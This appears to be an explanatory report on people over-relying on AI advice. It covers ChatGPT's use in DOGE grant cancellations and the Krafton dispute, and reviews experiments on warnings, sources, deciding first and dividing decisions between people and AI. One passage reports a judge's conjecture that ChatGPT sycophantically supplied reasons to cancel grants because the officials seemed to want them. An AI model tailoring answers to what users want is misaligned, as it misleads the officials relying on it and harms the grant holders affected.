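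On May 7, 2026, Judge McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The court permanently barred the government from enforcing them and ordered it to rescind the notices, according to the law firm LCW's summary, *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that the government had argued that ChatGPT, not government officials, decided which grants to cut. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the government.

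### Wrong answers and an undefined term

The answer about the plastics industry is wrong on any ordinary definition of DEI. The answer about the newspapers is harder to judge, because preserving underrepresented voices relates to inclusion in a broad sense, yet McDonald testified that he didn't consider the grant to be DEI. Without a definition of the term, such cases have no correct answer, and nobody can say how often ChatGPT was wrong. The words "at all" also meant that a model following its instructions literally would have flagged many grants with only a passing connection to DEI.

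McMahon suggests another explanation, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This form of sycophancy is plausible, especially for an answer as strange as the one about plastics, but it is the judge's untested conjecture. Fox could have run a simple test by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions and asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI. If ChatGPT had said yes to both this and the original question about the same grants, its answers would have depended more on the wording than on the projects.

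A more accurate model would have been better at finding grants that expressed viewpoints the government disfavoured, but cancelling them would still have been unlawful. McMahon accepted that some of ChatGPT's answers identified themes people commonly associate with DEI, while others plainly didn't. She found the same constitutional fault either way, because the government was cancelling grants for the viewpoint it thought they expressed.

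Fox may have left the answers unchecked because he trusted ChatGPT too much or because he didn't mind whether they were right, and we can't tell which from his behaviour. He had no evidence of how well ChatGPT could sort humanities grants, and he used its answers after giving it only a short description and a term he hadn't defined, which looks like over-trust. But if cancelling the wrong grant had no consequences for him, he would have had no reason to check, even if he thought ChatGPT was wrong half the time.

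### Whether a different answer would have mattered

One way to tell whether someone treated an AI as an oracle is to ask whether the opposite answer would have led him to the opposite decision. If he already knew what he wanted, and used the AI to help him get it or to justify it, he would have made the same decision either way.

In the grants case, most of the evidence points to the second kind of user. DOGE's lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden survived. Even if a "no" from ChatGPT had saved all 40, which is unlikely, its answers would have spared fewer than 3 percent of the grants. The survivors were mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". Adam Wolfson, another senior official at the agency, testified that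 Fox and Cavanaugh eventually made clear that they wanted to cancel any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI. Under that rule, a "no" from ChatGPT did not protect a grant from cancellation.

Fox had also formed views before he used ChatGPT. By the time he first met the agency's leaders, he had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted that these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views.

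The argument that ChatGPT had some influence on the cancellations rests on the grants that staff had marked not applicable. The agency's review had given no reason to cancel them, and ChatGPT supplied one for each grant it flagged. If Fox had needed to write the reasons himself, he might have had time for fewer. But the two men were in a hurry and had already shown that they could select grants with a keyword search, so ChatGPT may only have saved them the work of writing reasons.

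Kim came closer to testing whether ChatGPT's answer would change his decision, because he got an unwelcome answer and carried on. He would probably have carried on after a welcome one too.

### Following the advice that fits

Public officials may favour welcome advice without intending to. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) use the term selective adherence for following an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype one holds. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, repeated that result. It also found that people followed advice more often when it fitted stereotypes about a group, equally so for algorithms and human experts.

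The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. That is a reasonable guess, but the results are still mixed, and the negative one comes from civil servants, the group the theory is about. The positive result also isn't specific to AI, since someone looking for support may find it as easily in a consultant's report.

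Suppose an official reviews grants with an AI and follows it only when it agrees with the official's own view:

| Official's own view | AI's recommendation | Decision if the AI is an oracle | Decision if the official follows only welcome advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Cancel | Cancel | Cancel |
| Cancel | Keep | Keep | Cancel |
| Keep | Cancel | Cancel | Keep |
| Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

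The last column is identical to the first. The official makes the same decisions he would have made without the AI, but some of them now appear to have its support. Improving the AI or warning him that it makes mistakes wouldn't change any of these decisions. Someone who later looked only at cancelled grants with a matching recommendation could easily conclude, mistakenly, that he defers to machines.

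Real people are probably less consistent than this. Someone who leans toward a choice but hesitates to act on it may go ahead once an AI backs it. The advice then changes the outcome, but only toward the choice the person already favored. This could have happened with Kim. By the start of June, he had the motive and the idea of dismissing the three men, but the steps he took over the following weeks came largely from ChatGPT's plan. Without a plan, he might have complained about the contract and then paid.

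### Instrument or excuse

Krafton used ChatGPT to help work out what to do and what to say, not as an excuse. It never told the studio or its fans that it was acting on ChatGPT's advice, and the reason it gave for the dismissals was that the game wasn't ready. Will found that Krafton had been looking for a pretext, but that pretext didn't involve appealing to ChatGPT's authority.

The same is mostly true of the grants while the cancellations were under way. McDonald saw ChatGPT's reasons without knowing where they came from, so he couldn't have been swayed by their coming from an AI. The notices to grant holders didn't mention ChatGPT or DEI. They said, among other things, that the agency was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. When the plaintiffs sued, the government at first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them showed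 that anyone had used AI. The use of AI emerged only after the judge ordered the government to produce more documents and it handed over about 3,700.

The government later argued in court that ChatGPT had made the decisions. People can blame a machine for a choice even if they never trusted it and would have made the same choice without it. McMahon rejected that defence in this case because officials who choose an instrument remain responsible for what they do with it. That reasoning applies whether or not Fox believed ChatGPT's answers. Likewise, Will didn't need to decide how much Kim trusted the chatbot, because Krafton had broken the contract either way.

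For this reason, neither ruling can prove that over-trust in ChatGPT caused the harm. The Krafton ruling shows that a chief executive got an accurate warning from a chatbot, kept using it, and carried out most of the plan it gave him, but not that he would have paid without the plan. The grants ruling shows that unchecked AI answers became the stated reasons on an official list, and that McDonald, the official whose name went on the notices, didn't know where those reasons came from. A rule requiring a senior person's signature would not have prevented this, because DOGE staff added McDonald's signature themselves. Most of those grants would probably have been cancelled even without ChatGPT.

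Court records are also a poor place to look for ordinary deference to AI. Cases reach court when somebody has lost enough money to sue, and the private messages that show how people used an AI usually come out only because the other side demands them. These disputes tend to involve people who badly wanted a particular result. The film producer had no preferred script, she breaks no contract by funding the one the chatbot picked, and the writers of the other two may never learn that she asked it.

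## Which review practices have been tested, and what they did

To discourage staff from deferring to an AI, a company can have them decide before consulting it, attach a warning to its answers, ask it for sources, or train staff in its use. Researchers have tested all of these practices, and the need for some such measure is fairly clear. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

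Most of the practices change how often people follow the AI. Fewer make people better at telling its good answers from its bad ones, and a practice that only lowers reliance can help in an experiment and do harm in an office. Suppose a forced pause makes people follow wrong advice 45 percent of the time instead of 60, and right advice 70 percent of the time instead of 80. On 100 yes-or-no questions where the AI is wrong on 50, they avoid 7.5 mistakes and make 5 new ones. If the AI is wrong on only 10, they avoid 1.5 mistakes and make 9 new ones. The error rate above which the pause helps is:

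break-even error rate = drop in following right advice ÷ (drop in following right advice + drop in following wrong advice)

Here it is 10 ÷ 25, or 40 percent. Experimenters often make their AI wrong on a quarter or half of cases to get enough mistakes to study. This makes any practice that lowers reliance look better than it would with a more accurate AI.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments, and researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied them to AI advice in an experiment where people made nutrition decisions with suggestions that were sometimes wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that withholding information or making people commit to their own answer first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations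 do. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people tended to find the most effective devices frustrating or cumbersome.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a later, less encouraging study of 373 people, in which three such devices failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The devices failed particularly with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need such help most.

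Kokje and colleagues tested different ways of showing people an AI's answers in a face-matching task, using an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer. They asked in about 27 percent of cases and tended to follow the answer, but they were no more accurate overall than when it appeared automatically. In another experiment, 86 people judged some pairs of photographs first without the AI, and saw its answer only if it contradicted theirs. For other pairs, they saw the AI's answer from the start.

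| Share of all decisions | AI's answer shown from the start | Person decides first, AI's answer shown only if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer from the AI | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Saw a wrong answer from the AI and accepted it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer | – | 1.9% |
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

In the second row, deciding first appears to cut over-reliance by more than half. But people who decided first also made some of the AI's mistakes on their own, with no disagreement to prompt a second look. Counting those cases, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer 2.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than when people saw the AI's answer from the start. The finding that people follow an AI less after committing to a different answer covers only cases where they had already seen a reason to disagree, so part of the difference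 comes from which cases are counted. The difference in overall accuracy could be chance.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear difference in overall scores between doctors who saw an AI's analysis first and doctors who worked out their own first. In the trial, 70 American doctors received written cases and used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs and comment on both. Those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85 percent. The others averaged 75 percent before seeing it and 82 percent afterwards. The three-point gap could easily be chance, because the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored nearly nine points higher.

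The AI alone averaged 87 percent, and the researchers didn't deliberately make any of its advice wrong. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether deciding first protects people from bad advice. With an AI this good, deciding first may mainly have led some doctors to keep their own weaker answers. It also took longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631, though this difference too could be due to chance.

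Deciding first also influenced the AI's answers, which the scores don't show. The doctors who went first typed their diagnoses into the system before it produced its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake such a match for confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the doctor's own answers. Six doctors departed from the instructions, sometimes by pasting in the case without their own answers, and may have got a more independent opinion as a result.

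### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Changing how the AI's answer looks is easier than changing when people see it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three such changes in an experiment with 400 people. Each person worked on two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For the logic questions, the researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was wrong.

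One group got an ordinary answer with an explanation. A second got the same, followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw some words highlighted in pink or red to show where the model's confidence in its wording was lower. The fourth got text that argued for the answer without stating it or left out the last step of the calculation, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

On the logic questions, highlighting and hidden answers made people keep their own answer more often when the advice was wrong. They also seemed to make people follow right advice less often, though this drop could be chance. The reminder worked better, because people who saw it followed wrong advice less often and right advice more often. On the jar task, none of the three changes made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

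The plainest method came out best, which is a little odd because it put the same sentence under every answer and so gave no clue about which answer to doubt. The sentence may have prompted people to read more carefully, or the result may have been luck. With three methods and two tasks, there was roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would look significant even if none of the methods worked. The groups' final accuracy didn't differ detectably, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent reminder.

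Across all the groups, people got 36 percent of the logic questions right alone and 46 percent after seeing the AI's advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have got 62 percent. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they chose wrongly between the two answers than after they chose correctly.

Highlighting shows where the model could have written a different word, which isn't the same as showing where it could be wrong. A model may give "big" and "large" similar probabilities in a true sentence and assign a high probability to a false date. Still, Bo and colleagues cite an earlier test in which highlighting reduced over-reliance among people using an AI search tool to choose a car. That task is closer to a financial decision than one involving a jar of chickpeas.

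People took significantly longer to deal with hidden answers. Holding back part of an answer may also remove information that helps people check it. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when given partial solutions than when given no explanation, and even less when given complete solutions.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The rationales in the MIT Solve experiment made people agree with the AI more without improving their choices any further. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked for features of a chatbot's answer that might do better. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself.

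The researchers then had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Its answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more. Sources made people follow wrong answers less and right answers more, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and this held for answers that looked like an ordinary chatbot's.

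People also followed wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was none. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions. These arose naturally and the researchers didn't add them at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Looking for contradictions also won't catch every wrong answer, because a chatbot can be wrong without contradicting itself.

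Sources probably work better than explanations because they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reach a similar view in their research review and suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

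If that is right, some explanations should work better than others. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary of a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports that radiologists did best when the AI showed its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist more to compare with the image than a list does.

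Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and an earlier experiment in which people rarely clicked the links to sources. People were also more confident in their answers when they saw sources, and less likely to ask follow-up questions. Sources could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing if people don't open them.

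### Splitting the advice into parts

Separate verdicts on the parts of a decision might be easier to check than one overall verdict. The used-car experiment tested this by showing some people the AI's separate judgments of the photographs and the specifications. Half the participants saw explanations, making four groups of 60.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
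|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The rise from 61.8 to 66.9 percent came from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. The extra information barely helped them spot its errors. The middle columns add up to 112 for the first group and about 113 for the last, where 100 would mean people could not tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones at all.

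Showing separate verdicts was meant to reveal the AI's uncertainty, but it changed people's decisions only when the two verdicts matched. People treated a match as further proof, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts matched. When the verdicts conflicted, people behaved much as if they hadn't seen the conflict, though it could have prompted them to check the photographs again. Outside the experiment, a match may well be a sign that the AI is right, so trusting it isn't always a mistake.

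Every participant also had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds. All four groups still scored well below the AI's own 75 percent, so the compulsory wait was not enough to make them good judges of its advice.

A second AI opinion can cause similar problems. Mishra and colleagues describe earlier research in which a second opinion that disagreed with the first made people rely on the first less, whether or not it was right. When a panel of AI advisers was unanimous, people relied on it too much, and when the panel was badly split, they hesitated. In a more promising study, people and an AI system gave separate opinions on each aspect of a decision, then discussed the ones where they differed. People relied on the system more appropriately than they did with ordinary explanations. This method took more effort than reading a second opinion because people had to form their own view on each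 aspect.

Adding a person has also had mixed results. In Skitka's study, two-person crews made as many errors as people flying alone, but executives who discussed Nvidia with their peers improved their forecasts. The crew members shared a screen and an aid, so they may have had little new information to give each other.

### Warnings about AI error

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of warnings. Participants pretended to be doctors and classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours was more common. An AI labelled each of the 60 images for them and was wrong on ten, all with the same close ratio of the two colours.

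In the first experiment, some of the 175 participants read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 participants, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors. The table shows how often people misclassified the images that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stated error rate | 13% | 29% | – |
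| 2, general warning | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The general warning roughly halved these errors in the first two experiments, but its effect in the third was small enough to be due to chance. The second and third experiments were nearly identical, and their average error rate was about 24 percent with the warning and 32 percent without it. That improvement would be useful if real, but people with no AI did far better.

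Another group in the first experiment read the same fact stated positively, that 80 percent of the AI's recommendations were correct. This group made errors on 20 percent of the misleading images. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the error rate than the accuracy. They may be right, but the difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance.

Warned participants did about as well as the others on images that the AI labelled correctly, so the warning didn't simply make people reject every label. However, the task made it unusually easy to tell correct labels from wrong ones. Anyone suspicious of a label could check it by looking at the image, much as people using Skitka's simulator could check the gauges.

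People also seemed to know already that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, those who got no information about its accuracy slightly overestimated how often it had been wrong, at 22 percent of the time, yet they were the group it misled most. A general warning may achieve little because people already believe that the AI can be wrong.

The warning may have had a longer-lasting benefit. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI kept making some of its mistakes after it was switched off. Those who had not been warned misclassified the kind of image the AI had got wrong 24 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those who had been warned and 6 percent for people who had never used the AI. The warned group's error rate was not clearly different from either of the others.

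Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the practices they review. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no detectable difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In one study, it improved checking and appropriate reliance on three kinds of task. For example, an investor who learned that chatbots predict recent price rises will continue would know which forecasts to doubt.

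### Training and traffic lights

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of automation bias among doctors, which took place in Pakistan that summer. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half the doctors.

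*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, while those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These scores cover all six cases, including three where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

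Twenty hours of training therefore didn't make the doctors safe from bad advice, even though looking at it was optional. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so it isn't clear whether doctors did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have done alone.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), the same team tried combining the training with cues about the AI's accuracy. Seventy-two trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a coloured "traffic light" and score beside each recommendation. The light and score came from three other AI models, which had each rated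 the recommendation's accuracy.

Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Unlike a general warning, the traffic light varied from case to case, so doctors could use it to decide which recommendations to check. But the overall score doesn't show whether they rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both. The trial also combined the light with the general accuracy figure, so it can't show which helped.

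The doctors were partly relying on three AIs to decide when to doubt a fourth. This can work when the models make different mistakes, as they may on medical facts. It would be less useful to a producer if the models tend to rate films alike.

### The practices compared

The table below leaves out the practice of planting errors to keep reviewers alert, because Yin and colleagues tested it only on simulated reviewers. It includes the monetary incentives and immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave gave people solving puzzles. Compared with most of the other practices, these more clearly improved people's ability to tell correct AI answers from wrong ones.

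| Practice | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Cost in time | Tried on creative or financial choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, AI shown only if it disagrees | Accepted less often once shown, but shared mistakes went unnoticed | Rejected less often | A second decision after each disagreement | No comparison; tested on faces |
| Deciding first, AI always shown | Not tested with deliberate errors | No clear overall difference from seeing the AI first | Perhaps a minute per medical case | No |
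| Reminder to verify | Followed less on logic questions | Followed more on logic questions | One sentence to read | No |
| Highlighted uncertain words | Followed less on logic questions | Perhaps followed less | Colours to interpret | An earlier test on choosing a car |
| Hidden answer | Followed less | Perhaps followed less | Significantly longer | No |
| Explanation | Usually followed more | Usually followed more | More to read | Yes: social ventures, pensions, used-car prices |
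| Clickable sources | Followed less | Followed more | Time to open the links | No |
| Separate verdicts | Followed more | Followed more | More to read | Used-car prices |
| Warning about errors | Followed less in two experiments, no clear effect in a third | No clear change | A few sentences to read | Kenyan businesses, but with no unwarned group for comparison |
| Twenty hours of training | Still did serious harm; benefit of training unknown | Unknown | 20 hours | No |
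| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Total score rose; separate effect unknown | Total score rose; separate effect unknown | A glance, plus running three more models | No |
| Money and immediate feedback | Followed less | Followed slightly more | Someone must know the answer at once | No |

Several entries rest on a single experiment, and the experiments differ too much for anyone to rank the practices by comparing their effects.

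### From logic puzzles and patients to scripts and shares

In the experiments with the best results, people had something to check, either the colours in the tissue images or the facts in the sources. Similar practices should help with the factual parts of a creative or financial decision, such as a budget, a contract or a company's debts, but there is much less reason to expect them to help with the choice itself. A producer who has checked every fact in the chatbot's four paragraphs may trust its choice of script more, even though her checks didn't show whether that choice is right.

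The medical trials are closer to a producer's work than the jellybean task is, because the doctors applied professional knowledge to cases with conflicting evidence. They suggest that expertise helps but doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 percent to 20 among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 percent to 46 among the most experienced. The AI was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it. A radiologist gets more chances to learn from mistakes than a producer who funds one film a year, so a producer's experience may protect her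 less.

These results also may not apply to more accurate AI. The reminder to verify and the traffic light both looked good in tests where half the advice was wrong (three of six cases for the traffic light). With a model that is wrong one time in 20, a practice could lower people's accuracy if it makes them reject even a little more good advice. With an investment, though, preventing one ruinous purchase may be worth several missed gains.

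Review practices have had little direct testing on creative work. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write about an O. Henry short story, with AI suggestions for some of the tasks. People's writing tended to resemble the suggestions they had seen. The researchers then built a tool that shows writers, as they type, how closely their text matches the AI's. It seemed to make the four students who tried it more aware of what they were borrowing. A test with four people is too small to show whether the tool changes how much writers borrow, and borrowing less wouldn't necessarily make the writing better.

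Deciding before asking the AI may help more in creative work than the experiments on faces and diagnoses suggest, because those experiments could measure only whether people reached the right answer. If the theatre director works out what he wants his theatre to do before he asks the AI, he has already made the part of the decision that no forecast can settle, even if he then takes its advice.

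## Deciding what to delegate and how to review the rest

Human review helps only if the reviewer's changes improve decisions on balance, and in many experiments they didn't. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment who used the 85 percent accurate AI would have done better to accept every recommendation, and so would the people judging used-car prices. A company that adds more review because it worries that people trust AI too much may therefore be paying for review that makes its decisions worse.

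### How people make good advice worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the analysis of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without one, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Many studies report only the first comparison, though the second matters more to a company that could let the AI decide by itself.

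| Type of experiment | Person and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

The last two rows differ most, and one set of experiments in the analysis suggests why. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds, both alone and with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task. On the reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. On the birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

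The positive figure for creative tasks doesn't help the film producer much. It comes from 34 results about making things, such as texts and images, while she is choosing among three finished scripts. Her task is a decision, and for decisions, combining people and AI usually led to a worse outcome than using whichever was better alone.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with an AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data probably contain some mistakes, but the result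 closely matches the earlier one, which came from almost entirely different studies.

Results were better in experiments where people and the AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways that explain the result. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The losses are therefore evidence against that arrangement only, and people might add more by doing a separate part of the work.

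### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested one way to divide the work. American adults judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and were paid for accuracy. They could search the web, and for many of the statements they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. GPT-4o had no web access. The researchers had adjusted its estimates against known answers, so that about 70 percent of the statements rated 70 percent likely to be true really were true.

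In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When the AI was unsure, they added something useful. At a rating of 50 percent, where the AI could only guess, they were right 62 percent of the time. When the rating was below about 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to follow the AI. The researchers then compared several arrangements in a second stage:

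| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who see its exact probability | 74.9% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who don't see it | 74.7% |

Both people and the AI were useful, but once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability added almost nothing. Even a formula that combined the AI's probabilities with people's estimates would have reached only 75.3 percent.

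People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly balanced. They looked less carefully at the confident cases, but they still overrode the AI too often. Their behaviour looks like that of the recruiters with the better AI, so a manager could mistake it for a sign that staff were deferring too much.

Agarwal and colleagues traced most of this to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Statements that participants called definitely false were true 29 percent of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting people's underuse of the AI's information. An earlier study found the reverse in radiologists, who assessed their own information fairly accurately but gave the AI too little weight. Amateurs may therefore need to learn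 how often their own judgments are wrong, while professionals may need to learn how accurate the AI is.

Human review may add less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict what would happen with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 86.4 percent of the statements right with web access. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. By the same method, people deciding with GPT-4o's help do slightly better than GPT-4o alone. The best arrangement with the newer model would still send people about 14 percent of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7 percent. No new experiment tested these predictions, which assume that people react to a given probability in the same way whichever model it comes from. The researchers also examined 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes and found that 12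 were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the recorded answers.

Dividing work by the AI's confidence makes sense only if its confidence scores reflect how often it is right. The researchers had thousands of statements with known answers to adjust the scores in their study. A producer who asks a chatbot how sure she should be about the second script gets a number that nobody has checked against how any films performed.

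### Investors who intervene and forecasters who tie

There is less evidence from real investing, but it supports the same conclusion. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of people using an AI-powered investment adviser. Investors acted on its recommendations, and those who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took. This doesn't prove that intervening caused the worse returns, because those investors may already have differed from the others, for example by being more anxious or more fond of trading. But the finding makes it hard to assume that intervening protects investors' savings from the AI's mistakes.

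On general forecasting questions, even the best human forecasters now have little or no advantage over AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals' team won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, it had won by 20 points. In September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records.

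An ordinary investor who overrides one of these systems on a hunch about an election or an interest rate will probably make the forecast worse. But the winning systems are mostly specialised, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) puts general chatbots about six months behind them. The bots also vary a good deal in quality. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals, so averaging every available AI won't give an investor a first-rate forecast. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

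A film studio wants to know what will happen if it makes a particular film. That is a conditional forecast, so few of the studio's decisions resemble a forecasting contest. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

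### What to review

These results support reviewing an AI's recommendation when the reviewer has relevant information that the AI lacks, when mistakes would be serious and hard to reverse, or when the question is about goals or taste. They support leaving other decisions to the AI and checking its record from time to time.

The part about costly mistakes needs a qualification, because high stakes are no help if the reviewer can't recognise a mistake. The value of reviewing a batch of decisions is:

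value of review = savings from errors corrected − losses from right answers spoiled − cost of the reviewer's time

Suppose an AI gets ten of 100 decisions wrong, each mistake costs $20,000, and reviewing all 100 takes $30,000 of staff time. A reviewer who corrects six errors and spoils two right answers saves $80,000, or $50,000 after staff time. A reviewer who corrects four and spoils four saves nothing, so the company loses the $30,000. If each mistake cost $2 million instead, the first reviewer would be far more valuable, but the second would still save nothing. If the second reviewer spoiled five, the company's loss would grow with the cost of each mistake.

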